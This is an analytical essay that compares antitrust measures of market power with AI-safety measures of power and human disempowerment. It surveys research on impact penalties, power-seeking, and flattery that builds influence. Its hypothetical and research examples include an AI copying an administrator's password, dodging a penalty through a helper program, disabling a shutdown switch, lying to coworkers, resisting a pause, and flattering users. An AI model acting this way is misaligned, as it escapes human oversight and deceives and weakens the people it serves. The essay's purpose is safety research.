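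Suppose a judge cannot tell whether an exclusivity rebate on paint saves buyers $1 million a year or costs them that much. If she wrongly bans it, the ban lasts 20 years and costs buyers $20 million. If she wrongly allows it, a new paint company ends the monopoly after five years, and buyers lose $5 million. If p is the probability that the rebate is harmful, the expected cost of banning it is (1 − p) × $20 million, and the expected cost of allowing it is p × $5 million. She should therefore ban the rebate only if p is above 80 percent.

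*The Easterbrook Theorem*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, similarly treats the standard of proof as a way to balance the two errors. It points out that Easterbrook thought the prospect of monopoly profits limits the harm from a mistaken acquittal, not that markets correct themselves perfectly.

There is some evidence that mistaken bans last. In 1911 the Supreme Court prohibited manufacturers from setting minimum retail prices by contract, and it kept the automatic ban until *Leegin* in 2007, although Congress let states allow such contracts for nearly four decades in between. But rulings for defendants can last too, as the recoupment requirement from *Brooke Group* has protected companies accused of predatory pricing since 1993. If that requirement was a mistake, competitors entering one market did not correct the rule for other markets.

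Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of Error Cost Analysis*, accepts the method but rejects several assumptions that conservatives build into it, including that markets correct themselves and that bad precedents outlast market power. If the paint monopoly also lasted 20 years, the judge should ban the rebate whenever harm was more likely than not. Even a 2020 article in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*, which calls Easterbrook's prescription fundamentally sound, says his view of the relative harms needs some adjustment.

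Dependence and political power may be even less likely to correct themselves. Prices on the platform are already low, so a new marketplace would struggle to attract shoppers by undercutting it. The new marketplace could offer sellers a lower fee, but sellers who moved would have to leave their reviews behind and hope that shoppers followed.

Political influence is more worrying because a firm can use it to keep competitors out. Suppose the paint manufacturer has a 30 percent chance of obtaining a law that protects its monopoly for 40 years. The monopoly would then last 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 40 = 15.5 years on average. The judge should therefore ban the rebate if the probability of harm is above about 56 percent, rather than 80 percent.

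The objection seems right, but nobody knows whether 30 percent is realistic. The evidence shows that firms spend more on lobbying after merging, but not that they obtain laws lasting decades. Influence can also fade when a new party takes office or another industry lobbies on the other side. Officials could also do lasting damage by misusing a power to police influence.

### Three reasons a harm goes uncounted

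The law may leave out a harm on principle, because nobody can measure it well, or because it appears too late. We can tell which reason applies by asking how a judge who knew everything about the present would treat the harm. If she would ignore it, the law excludes it on principle. If she would count it now, the obstacle in real cases is measurement. If she would count it only once it appeared, the obstacle is timing.

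When a discount chain undersells a shopkeeper, the consumer welfare standard excludes the shopkeeper's loss on principle, so better data on shopkeepers would make no difference. Hovenkamp contrasts Congress's choice to control prices with many states' attempts to restrain corporations by limiting where they could operate and what they could do. He says the Supreme Court has stated consumer-focused goals more than 70 times since 1911. Anyone who wants the law to protect the shopkeeper has to argue that the focus on consumers is wrong or persuade Congress to change it.

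Measurement would be the main obstacle if the valve maker merged with an elevator manufacturer. As in the Illumina case, rivals might get worse access to something they need. Cheolas (2026) says in *FTC IonQ Review Unearths A Divide In Vertical Merger Remedy* that such theories of harm are well established but difficult to prove. Courts recognize that these mergers can also bring savings, and a plaintiff has no equivalent of the market-share presumption for mergers between competitors. Better evidence would help here, and so would requiring the companies to prove that the merger is safe.

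In the lock merger, the company that now lobbies for bicycle lanes may lobby for a tariff on foreign locks in ten years, and no data about today would reveal that. Congress could let judges review a merger again after some years, but by then the companies may have closed factories and combined their staff, which would make them hard to separate.

People sometimes give one of these reasons when they mean another. An official who says political influence is too hard to measure should welcome a better measure of it. If she would ignore that measure, she objects to counting influence at all and should defend that view instead.

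### Measuring the effect of specific conduct

Nachbar (2026), in *Causation and Power in Antitrust Enforcement*, thinks the measurement problem is smaller than it looks. Antitrust law prohibits only conduct that harms competition, so a court has to judge only how a particular agreement, practice or transaction changes competition, not how much competition the market has. No one needs to measure the water in a rain barrel to know that a hole in the bottom will let water out. The plaintiff still has to show that the conduct caused the change.

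This works very well for the movers. They set prices separately before their agreement but not afterward, so a judge can see that competition has fallen without knowing how strong it was before. The discount chain is safe because the plaintiff cannot point to any harmful conduct. The lock merger is more difficult because it lowers costs but also removes a competitor, and these effects work against each other.

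Nachbar's approach is less useful when power builds up without any single act that a court could condemn. The platform's sellers may have become captive simply by collecting good reviews for ten years. A company could also buy 20 small rivals one at a time, and a judge might reasonably find that each purchase made almost no difference, even though together they left customers with nowhere else to go.

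### How firms adapt to a known measure

Firms also change their behavior once they know what regulators measure. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. If the size judge's limit became law, the platform's owners could split it into four companies with $7.5 billion in revenue each, keep all four, and leave the sellers' contracts unchanged. Each company would pass the test, but the sellers would be no better off.

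Regulators want firms to adapt in some ways. If the platform passed a dependence test by letting sellers take their reviews to other sites, the sellers would really be freer. The problem arises when a firm can improve its score without reducing the harm.

Since the 1970s, for example, American law has required companies to notify the government before completing a merger above a certain size. In 2001 an amendment raised the threshold from about $15 million to $50 million, according to Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019). The amendment meant that the authorities would no longer hear about the smaller mergers in advance, though it did not legalize any that had been illegal before.

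Wollmann (2019) found in *Stealth Consolidation* that antitrust investigations of newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero, while newly exempt mergers between competitors rose sharply. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the number of these mergers rose after 2001 relative to other newly exempt ones. A general boom in small deals would not easily explain this gap, because it should have increased both. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to companies responding to the reduced scrutiny.

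Truth on the Market objects that this does not show the extra mergers hurt anyone. Some may have been efficient deals that the cost of filing had previously discouraged. But Wollmann later found harm in one industry, kidney dialysis. In *How to Get Away with Merger*, he reports that exempt mergers almost completely avoided enforcement, increased concentration and made care worse, as measured by hospitalizations and deaths. A judge who looked only at prices could have missed the decline in care. The basic threshold has since risen to $134 million, according to Wollmann's summary of the dialysis research.

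Companies can also adapt in court. In *The Market Definition Trap*, Singer (2026) says defendants argue for broad market definitions to make their market power look smaller, citing Netflix and Live Nation. A broad definition is sometimes correct, but arguing about it takes time and money. Singer thinks this hurt the FTC in its case against Meta's acquisition of Within. The judge accepted the agency's market definition, but by then the agency had devoted much of its effort to that issue instead of the competition that would be lost.

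Nvidia took a nonexclusive license to the technology of Groq, which designs AI chips, and agreed to hire its key employees instead of buying the company. The companies did not notify the antitrust agencies, apparently because of this structure, which may have meant they did not have to. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) reports that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia in March, suggesting that it may have broken a rule against structuring deals to avoid notification. Their letter is an allegation, and a company might prefer a license for other reasons, such as not wanting the rest of the business.

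## Counting an AI system's own power

Suppose a company asks an AI system to sort its old files. The system could finish sooner by copying the administrator's password, because it would no longer have to wait for people to open folders. The same password would help if the company had asked it to answer customers or test the network. The designer could forbid copying passwords, but the system might then find another kind of access that nobody had thought to forbid. A power penalty could discourage all these kinds of access at once, and the most direct way to write one is to measure what the system itself can do.

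### Why a system might seek power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that many intelligent agents would probably pursue certain things because they help achieve a wide range of goals. Money and computing power are obvious candidates. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a related result for simplified environments, in which an agent moves from state to state and collects a reward in each. The paper examines how often an action would still be best if the rewards were shuffled among the states.

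Suppose an agent can either shut itself down permanently or enter a room and stay in one of two places. The three outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3, in some order. Shutdown is worth 3 in two of the six possible orders. In the other four, the agent does better by entering the room. In this sense, most goals favor keeping options open.

However, a count of goals does not show what a particular system will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that an agent maximizes its actual rewards, not the shuffled versions, so an agent that values shutdown most will shut down. He also distinguishes between what is useful for a goal and what an agent will pursue. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare.

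Extra power is not always useful, either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) shows that new options cannot worsen the best outcome an agent can expect, provided that gaining them takes no time or resources and leaves the old options unchanged. In practice, gaining power seldom meets those conditions. Copying the password might take an hour and set off an alarm, and the company might respond by removing the access the system already had.

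Thorstad's objections are strong against confident predictions that AI systems will disempower humanity, but weaker against a power penalty, because a designer can add one as a precaution without knowing whether the system would otherwise seek power. However, a penalty can also stop a system from doing its job well, and how often it does so depends on what it counts as power.

### Attainable utility preservation

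*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced the best-known penalty of this kind, attainable utility preservation. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, which the system is not pursuing, to measure changes in its general ability to achieve things. For each action, the designer estimates the best the system could do on each auxiliary goal after taking that action and after doing nothing. The penalty adds up the absolute differences between the two estimates for all the auxiliary goals and multiplies the total by a weight.

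The table applies this to the password, with three auxiliary goals.

| Auxiliary goal | Value after doing nothing | Value after taking the password | Absolute change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Send a message to every employee | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Copy the customer records | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Keep the server room cool | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The penalty before weighting is 3 + 3 + 0 = 6. It applies because the system has become able to send messages and copy records, even though it has done neither and may never do so.

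Whether this changes the system's behavior depends on the weight. Suppose sorting the files with the password is worth 10, while asking the administrator to open each folder is worth 8 and leaves all three values unchanged. With a weight of 0.5, using the password is worth 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 7, so the system asks. With a weight of 0.2, it is worth 8.8, so the system uses the password. Any weight above one third makes the system ask, but the designer can't work out that threshold without knowing how much the shortcut is worth.

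The original formula also divides the penalty by a scale. One natural choice is the sum of the values after doing nothing. In the example that sum is 6, so the penalty becomes 6/6 = 1. If the designer multiplied every value by ten, the penalty would be 60/60, which is still 1. But the division doesn't correct for a change of units in only one goal. If the values in the first row were 20 and 50, the penalty would be 33/24, or about 1.4, even though the password gave the system the same abilities as before.

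Taking absolute values means that losses count as well as gains. An action that raised one value by 3 and lowered another by 3 would have a penalty of 6, not zero. Losses count, even though they don't add to an agent's power, because the method's inventors mainly wanted to prevent side effects, such as a cleaning robot breaking a vase, and damage often leaves an agent less able to achieve other goals. Gains count for a different reason, which one of the early experiments illustrates.

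### What the experiments tested

The 2019 experiments used five gridworlds, tiny puzzles where an agent moves one square at a time. In one, the shortest route to the goal pushed a box into a corner, where it would stay stuck. In another, a switch would shut the agent down before it reached the goal unless the agent disabled the switch first. With the penalty, the agent took a longer route around the box and left the switch alone, even when the researchers chose the auxiliary goals at random.

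In the switch puzzle, the agent is shut down if it does nothing, and it can then do very little. Disabling the switch therefore greatly increases its ability to reach auxiliary goals, and the agent is penalized for that increase. It would not have been penalized if the penalty counted only losses.

The next experiments used SafeLife, a set of larger puzzles in which patterns of cells grow and die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports that a single randomly generated auxiliary goal was enough for the agent to finish its tasks and avoid many side effects, with a modest drop in performance. The paper rightly calls this result surprising, since one random goal has no obvious connection to anything people care about. It probably works because an agent's abilities to reach different goals tend to rise and fall together, so an agent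 that destroys half the board makes most goals harder to reach, including the random one.

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes the resulting behavior as conservative and option-preserving. That seems right for these puzzles, but most of them tested whether an agent would break things. Only the switch puzzle clearly tested whether the agent would give up a chance to gain power. The agents were also far simpler than one that could sort a company's files.

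In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) identify three weaknesses in this approach: the designer has to compute the best achievable value for every auxiliary goal, has no principled way to choose the weight, and gets no guarantee about how often the system will misbehave. Their method replaces those values with scores from a group of overseers and adjusts the weight as mistakes occur.

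Choosing the auxiliary goals is also difficult. If the designer of the file-sorting system had tested only its ability to keep the server room cool, the penalty for taking the password would have been zero. Random goals make such an oversight less likely in a puzzle with a few dozen squares, but it is less clear what a random goal would be for a system with internet access, or how anyone would estimate the system's ability to achieve it.

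A system could also avoid the penalty by building a helper. Suppose it gives the password to a second program, which sorts the files but refuses to help the system with anything else. The system's values stay at 2, 3 and 1, so it incurs no penalty, although a program working on its behalf now has administrator access. A firm could similarly stay under a size limit by splitting into several companies. A regulator can at least add up the companies that share an owner, but a designer would need a rule for deciding which programs count as part of the system, including programs that did not exist when the designer wrote the penalty.

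Finally, *Be Considerate* (2021) notes that the method concerns the agent's own ability to achieve the auxiliary goals. If the system locked the accountants out of a folder that none of its auxiliary goals required, the penalty would be zero even though the accountants would lose a week's work.

### POWER and empowerment

Attainable utility preservation measures a change, but Turner and colleagues also proposed a measure, called POWER, of how much power an agent has in a given state. They calculate the most reward the agent could collect from that state onward for each of many goals, then take the average. They exclude the reward for the current state, which the agent can't control, and rescale the result so that it stays finite when the agent plans far ahead.

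Without those two adjustments, taking the password raises the average of the three values from 2 to 4. An average can hide changes that the earlier penalty would count, because a gain for one goal can cancel a loss for another.

Turner and colleagues also calculate POWER for goals that give each state a random value between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a single state, such as shutdown, has POWER of 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states has POWER of 2/3, because the better of two such values averages 2/3. If the agent can visit the second state but must come straight back, its POWER is lower, at about 0.61 when each step counts half as much as the one before. The last two agents can each reach two states but differ in POWER, so POWER measures more than the number of options.

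However, POWER does not depend on whether the options matter to anyone else. Thorstad imagines replacing shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move between freely but can never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 99 states, an agent there has POWER of 0.99, compared with 2/3 for an agent that can settle in either of two states in the real world. A penalty on POWER would therefore discourage the system from entering Dreamland, where it could do no harm.

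One could reply that, under sensible goals, one sheep-counting state would not differ much in value from another. Thorstad has some sympathy for that reply, but he notes that accepting it means giving up the method of counting states, which the argument about shutdown relies on. A designer therefore has to make sure the goals are chosen with care. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER is sensitive to this choice. If the only goal on the list were to be shut down, the shutdown state would have the most POWER.

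The basic definition also assumes that the agent always makes the best possible choice. A system that lacks the skill to exploit a password therefore has as much POWER as an expert hacker in the same position. This assumption may be a reasonable precaution with a system that learns quickly, but it would overstate the danger from one that does not.

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed a measure called empowerment, which does not require a list of goals. It measures how much information an agent's actions can carry into its future surroundings. Suppose an agent has eight buttons, and each reliably lights a different lamp. Someone who looked at the lamps could tell which button the agent had pressed, which is three bits of information, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If all eight buttons lit the same lamp, the agent would have no empowerment. If the lamps sometimes came on by themselves,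 it would have less than three bits, because an observer could not be sure which button it had pressed.

Empowerment doesn't measure how much the outcomes matter. A system that can choose among eight wallpapers has three bits of empowerment, while a system that can only decide whether a city has electricity has one. A penalty proportional to empowerment would be three times as large for the first system. POWER could avoid this mistake if some of its goals depended heavily on the city's electricity.

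Measured empowerment also depends on how far ahead the designer looks. After the system copies the password, its next action may be only to log in, so looking one step ahead could miss the gain. Looking much further ahead can also hide differences. If an agent can reach every room of a building within ten moves, a measure that covers ten moves gives every starting room the same score, even though the agent can get around faster from the central hall.

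Despite these flaws, empowerment seems to track much of what people ordinarily call power. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) trained agents to maximize empowerment in several environments. In Crafter, a survival game, the agents collected many kinds of materials, made a crafting table and used it to make tools, and learned to dodge and kill enemies. Dead agents have no empowerment, so it makes sense that these agents learned to survive, but they behaved differently from agents trained only to stay alive.

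These agents sought empowerment because their training rewarded it, so the experiment does not show that agents with other goals would do the same. It does suggest that a penalty on empowerment would discourage making useful tools as well as killing. The study also distinguishes between gathering empowerment and using it up on a particular skill. This distinction is a problem for a designer who penalizes only the empowerment a system has left. A system that used the administrator's password to delete the whole archive would have fewer choices afterward, so its score might improve. Attainable utility preservation partly protects against this because it uses absolute values, so a large loss of ability also adds to the penalty.

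### Adding up watts, money and influence

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2023, measures power more concretely. It consists of 134 text games in which a player reads a scene and chooses what to do next. Each scene has labels for how much power the player exercises in four forms: physical energy in watts, money, effects on others' well-being, and social influence. A player's power is the sum of all four over a whole playthrough, averaged across playthroughs. For example, a player with totals of 10 and 6 in two playthroughs would have a power of 8.

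This is much easier to compute than POWER because it doesn't require working out what the player could have done under many other goals. But it mostly covers power that shows up in the story. A duke who gets his way because everyone knows about his army may score low if he never has to mention it, much as lobbying reports miss an employer's unspoken threat to leave.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, used the labels to steer agents without retraining them. They trained an agent to score points in each of ten games, and trained classifiers on other games to predict which choices involved each kind of power or wrongdoing. During play, they mixed the agent's probabilities for each choice with probabilities based on the classifiers' predictions. For example, if the agent's probability of robbing a merchant is 80 percent and the classifier-based probability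 is 10 percent, an equal mix gives 45 percent.

The table shows their results. Points are a percentage of the maximum, and power is scaled so that a player that chooses at random scores 100.

| Agent | Points | Total power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100.0 |
| Trained only for points | 29.7 | 163.7 |
| Steered, equal mix | 15.6 | 96.4 |
| Steered, classifiers only | 11.9 | 87.9 |
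| Penalized during training | 27.7 | 106.3 |

The equal mix reduced power by 41 percent and the agent's points by 47 percent. When the classifiers made all the decisions, the agent scored no better than one choosing at random. Mujtaba and colleagues describe this as a necessary trade-off between reward and ethical behavior. Some of the trade-off probably is necessary, since these games often reward bad behavior.

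The last row suggests that much of the loss of points was avoidable. Pan and colleagues designed that agent, which was penalized during training for harmful choices, including power-seeking ones. It used 35 percent less power than the agent trained only for points and scored only 7 percent fewer points. It could presumably learn other ways to score during training, whereas the steered agents had already learned one way before steering discouraged it. Steering still has practical advantages, because it works on agents that are already trained and users can adjust it later. But users can also steer an agent toward seeking more power, as Mujtaba and colleagues did with the penalized agent, using the same classifiers.

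The classifiers' mistakes may explain more of the lost points. They detected most of the choices they were meant to find but also flagged many others by mistake. Judging from the published scores, only about one in nine of the choices they flagged for physical power involved it. Some results are also uncertain because there were only ten games. The fall in money from 150.9 to 91.3 was not statistically significant, because the results of the agents trained only for points varied so much from game to game. Mujtaba and colleagues add that games do not capture the complexity or the consequences of real decisions.

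### What adding unlike units assumes

Adding watts, dollars, well-being and influence together requires an exchange rate, even if nobody states one. Suppose a system can choose between plan A, which earns $2,000 and wins over one official, and plan B, which earns $1,000 and wins over three. If $1,000 and one official each count as one unit, plan A scores 3 and plan B scores 4, so a penalty on the total favors plan A. If $100 counts as one unit instead, plan A scores 21 and plan B scores 13, so the penalty favors plan B. The judges who disagreed about how much an independent shop was worth had the same problem, but they would have known that they disagreed.

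Comparing every score with a random player's makes 100 a convenient reference point, but it does not show how many dollars are as dangerous as one friendly official.

Adding also assumes that the value of each kind of power doesn't depend on how much the system has of the others. A system with 3 units of money and 3 of influence has the same total as one with 6 units of money and no influence, but the first may be much more dangerous because its influence can help it direct its money to the right people. Multiplying the two amounts would give 9 and 0, which seems too extreme, since a rich system with no influence still has some power.

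The exchange rate between kinds of power doesn't affect the ranking when one system has more of every kind. The agent trained only for points had more of all four kinds than the penalized agent, so any positive weights would rank them in the same order. The exchange rate matters more when a system can trade one kind of power for another. Mujtaba and colleagues also tested an agent that used the correct labels rather than the classifiers' guesses. When this agent avoided money, its money score fell to 38.6. But its total power averaged 89.4 across the four kinds of power it could avoid, so avoiding one kind seems to have left most of its other power intact.

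A designer could avoid needing an exchange rate between kinds of power by setting a separate limit for each, such as $500 and no contact with officials. The system could not then offset more influence by holding less money. The designer would still have to choose the limits, but could at least base them on what the task requires.

### The comparison with firm size

All these measures resemble firm size in antitrust, because they count what a system or firm could do before it has harmed anyone. This allows people to intervene early. A system that has copied a password but not used it is easy to deal with, and nobody has to prove what it intended. A more accurate measure of harm might come too late, after the system has used the password to lock the administrator out.

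The disadvantage is that capacity is often harmless. Just as a size limit would condemn the harmless discount chain, a power penalty would discourage a hospital's AI system from getting access to the pharmacy records it needs to spot dangerous drug combinations. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which proposes a metric of human power, calls it debatable whether a power-seeking robot is a problem if people's power grows along with the robot's.

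Courts reduce this problem by asking how a firm became large, and a designer could do something similar. If a hospital administrator grants access to the pharmacy records, the designer could include that access when recalculating the values for doing nothing, so that the system is penalized only for power nobody gave it. However, this exception gives the system a reason to talk people into granting access. It would also work badly if the administrator clicked "approve" on every request.

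Attainable utility preservation is closer to merger review than to a size limit because it measures changes in power. It is stricter than merger review in one respect, because it can add up small gains that a judge might excuse one at a time. But a system that already has the administrator's password is not penalized for keeping it, since it would still have the password if it did nothing. It is also not penalized for power it would have gained anyway. A company's staff could gradually forget how to find their own files while the system only sorts them, much as sellers can become dependent on a platform over time.

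Measures of capacity can also miss a system that can do very little but that others depend on, just as a size limit would miss the small valve maker. An AI system that only schedules operating rooms might score low on POWER, empowerment and the MACHIAVELLI total, even if the hospital could not operate on anyone without it.

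## Counting what people lose to an AI system

To catch cases like the hospital's scheduling system, some researchers measure what happens to people instead of what the system can do. They have measured how many goals people can achieve with a system's help, how much people could still secure if it worked against them, and how often it leads them to false beliefs or actions they regret.

### A number for human power

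Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that an AI system should try to increase people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The system would not try to work out which goals a person actually has, because those change and are hard to infer from behavior. It would consider many goals she might have and estimate her chance of achieving each one if she tried. Their human power metric squares these chances, adds them up and takes the logarithm to base 2:

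power = log₂(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

The measure gives power in bits. Someone who can be sure of getting any one of eight outcomes has three bits of power, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Squaring the chances gives more weight to outcomes a person can reliably get. Suppose she can choose between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of outcomes. She can then try for any of four outcomes, each with a chance of ½, so the sum of the squared chances is 4 × ¼ = 1 and her power is zero bits. If she could choose between two certain outcomes, she would have one bit.

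The chances also account for human error, so extra options can reduce a person's power. Suppose she is 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any one of the others. With 19 options, she picks the one she wants about 53 percent of the time and has 2.4 bits of power. With 100 options, she picks it only 17 percent of the time and has 1.5 bits. Empowerment, the older measure based on information, doesn't account for such mistakes.

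In August 2026 the same researchers published *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which derives a very similar formula from axioms. One axiom is that power should depend only on how achievable the goals are, not on what they are. Another is that adding an impossible goal should change nothing. A third is that power from unrelated choices should add up. Someone who can pick any of four lunches (two bits) and any of eight routes home (three bits) has 32 combinations, which is five bits because each bit doubles the number of options. With a few more axioms, including the preference for reliability, only the exponent is left to choose, and it must be greater than 1. The paper argues that 2 is a natural choice.

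The easiest axiom to dispute is that measured power doesn't depend on what the goals are. Being able to choose any of 64 fonts counts as six bits of power, while being able to accept or refuse an operation counts as one. Empowerment has the same problem when used to compare a choice of wallpapers with control over a city's electricity. The paper acknowledges that a list of goals can distort the result if some goals have more variations than others. It suggests treating every possible state of the world as a goal, which would remove the designer's discretion, but the fonts would still have 64 states and the operation two.

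### Sharing power among people

A system that serves several people also needs a way to combine measures of their power. In the simplest version, it divides 1 by each person's number of reliable options, adds up the results, and tries to keep the total low. Two people with two options each give a total of ½ + ½ = 1. If one of them is left with a single option, she alone contributes 1, so the total exceeds 1 however many options the other gains. The metric therefore protects a person's last choice from being traded away for the other's benefit.

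This protection weakens in larger groups. Three people with two options each give a total of 1.5. If one is left with a single option while the other two get five each, the total is 1 + ⅕ + ⅕ = 1.4, and this lower total counts as an improvement. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* gives a general rule with a parameter that sets how strongly the metric resists inequality. At a value of 1, as in the examples above, the metric protects a person's last choice against gains by one other person. At 3, it protects that choice against gains by seven others. A designer who wanted this protection for everyone in a company of 1,000 would need a value of about 10.

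Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a gridworld where a locked door blocked a person's way. In all five training runs, a robot rewarded only for increasing the person's power learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside. It never learned that the person wanted to reach a particular square. The result is encouraging, but the world was tiny and held only one person, and the experiment did not test whether the robot would make her depend on it. The 2026 paper contains only theory, with tests planned for a companion paper.

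### What the metric would lead a system to do

Both papers also work out how a system with this objective would behave in simple situations, and some of the predictions are attractive. Suppose a person gives the wrong command 10 percent of the time, and each step of delay makes the outcome worth 1 percent less. If the system obeys at once, her chance of getting what she wants, adjusted for delay, is 0.89. The chance rises to 0.96 if the system asks her to confirm, but asking a second time lowers it slightly, so the system asks once. The system would also make binding promises about how it will respond to commands, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

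Other predictions are more worrying. The system might deceive people about each other. Suppose two departments would both benefit from sharing their data, but each refuses because it expects the other to refuse. The system could tell each that the other has already agreed, so that both share and gain power. To discourage such lies, Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing differences between what people believe about one another and what the system predicts. They also say that the system might gain more power for itself than for people, for example by doing research that only it can understand.

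The system might also resist being turned off. According to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, it would usually let people pause it but would prevent them from destroying it, because they would then lose its help permanently. It would disable the pause button if people were likely to use it too often, or if they would lose too much power while it was paused. The system therefore has more reason to resist a pause when people depend on it more.

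Both papers reply that it is unclear whether these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase people's power as the metric measures it. This reply holds only if the system's estimates are right. A system that overestimated its usefulness would resist being paused for the same reason, and people would most want to pause it when its estimates were wrong. Heitzig and Potham recognize the general problem and recommend that the system pursue the metric only softly, choosing higher-scoring actions more often without always picking the highest-scoring one.

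### An adviser that people can ignore

People can ignore an AI system that only gives advice, but Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, shows mathematically how this safeguard can weaken over time. In the paper's example, a driver stops checking an assistant's directions because they are usually right, and a year later she can't work out the route alone.

The model tracks the adviser's influence, the share of the time that the person does what it recommends. Some messages, such as flattering ones, increase it. If each such message closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 100 percent, influence rises from zero to 10 percent, then 19, then about 27.

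Oberman measures the adviser's power and the person's power separately. The adviser's power is how far it could move events, for better or worse, from the course they would take without it. The person's power is what she can guarantee herself whatever the adviser says. Suppose that each day she can do a valuable task worth 1 or an easy one worth 0, and that left alone she always does the valuable one. If she follows the adviser 19 percent of the time, a hostile adviser could make her do the easy task on 19 percent of days, so she can guarantee only 0.81 a day on average. If both tasks were worth 1, the adviser could change what she did just as often but she would lose nothing, so it makes sense to keep the two measures separate.

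An adviser that always recommended the valuable task would leave her with 1 a day, but her guarantee would still be 0.81. Oberman writes that "Kindness does not restore the guarantee" and connects this measure to Pettit's idea of domination. The paper's overall index of loss instead compares what the person could have secured at the start with what she can expect from the adviser as it actually behaves, so it counts a kind adviser's help and her loss is zero.

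In the model, rewarding an adviser for users' approval is enough to make it build up influence, even if it has no goal of gaining power, because people who rely on it question its answers less and rate them more highly. Suppose a flattering message is slightly less useful and lowers approval by 0.1 now, but raises it by 0.01 in each later round. If rewards lose 5 percent of their value each round, those later gains are worth 0.097 in a 15-round session and 0.102 in a 16-round session. The best policy therefore includes flattery in the 16-round session but not in the 15-round one. A designer who trained and tested the adviser only in 15-round sessions would see no sign of the problem.

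Oberman compares this to companies that charge low prices to attract customers, then raise prices once switching is difficult. Khan feared that Amazon would do something similar.

The paper considers two main safeguards. A fixed cap on influence limits how much of the guarantee a person can lose, but the adviser may still gain from flattery below the cap. In the example, wiping the adviser's memory and accumulated influence every 15 rounds removes the incentive to flatter. Neither safeguard reverses harm that has already happened. If following one bad recommendation would do permanent damage and a cap kept influence at 5 percent, 20 bad recommendations would still carry a 64 percent chance of damage.

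The model is simple, and Oberman does not test it on real users. It assumes that a person either follows the advice or does what she would have done anyway, so she never uses the advice to make a better plan of her own. It also assumes that her skills don't fade, although the driver in the example can no longer find her way.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper defines a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

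A transcript seldom shows what someone values or does afterward, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to a patient's relationship with a doctor, who controls her access to medicine and much of what she knows about her health. That control creates a potential for harm even if the doctor never abuses it. To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models rate the conversations on a scale from none to severe. A severe case might involve an assistant confirming a user's belief that the government was plotting against him.

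| Finding | Share of conversations | Number in 1.5 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% | About 1,140 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% | About 720 |
| Signs that a user had taken actions that did not fit her values | 0.018% | About 270 |

The researchers looked for these signs in moderate cases too, so the second row is not simply a part of the first. Some users in the third group had sent partners or relatives messages that the assistant had drafted, and then regretted it. The study found no confirmed cases of users' value judgments becoming distorted.

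Sharma and colleagues think the figures for actual harm are probably too low, because someone who regrets following advice may never tell the assistant. The ratings are also rough. More than 95 percent were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and rating a moderate case as mild would still be within one level. An initial filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe problems.

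About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, conversations with this potential seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although the kinds of people giving feedback may also have changed. Users gave them a thumbs-up more often than average. This fits Oberman's assumption that reliance increases approval, though it doesn't show that one causes the other. It is also a reason not to use approval to measure what people gain.

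Sharma and colleagues treated dependence as a factor that might make disempowerment more likely, not as disempowerment itself. They recorded whether users had trouble functioning without the assistant, and the data supported the link. They also say that losing a skill is not necessarily disempowering, as with someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. That seems reasonable as long as the person can still rely on GPS.

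### The office assistant

In a hypothetical office, two administrators run the payroll, email and records systems, and the staff can achieve 90 percent of their goals at work. The company then gives an AI assistant full access to these systems. Over the next two years, the assistant's abilities hardly change, but the administrators leave, and the assistant changes the procedures without anyone writing down the new ones. The staff can now achieve 95 percent of their goals if the assistant cooperates, but only 40 percent if it does not.

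| Test | At the start | Two years later | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What staff achieve if the assistant cooperates | 90% | 95% | Passes |
| The assistant's average score on its auxiliary goals | 20.0 | 20.2 | Hardly changes |
| What staff achieve if it refuses | 90% | 40% | Fails |

None of the published papers discusses this office, so applying their metrics to it takes some interpretation. Attainable utility preservation would give only a small penalty, unless one of its auxiliary goals happened to be stopping the staff from working. The MACHIAVELLI total would probably be low too, because the assistant has never used its position against anyone.

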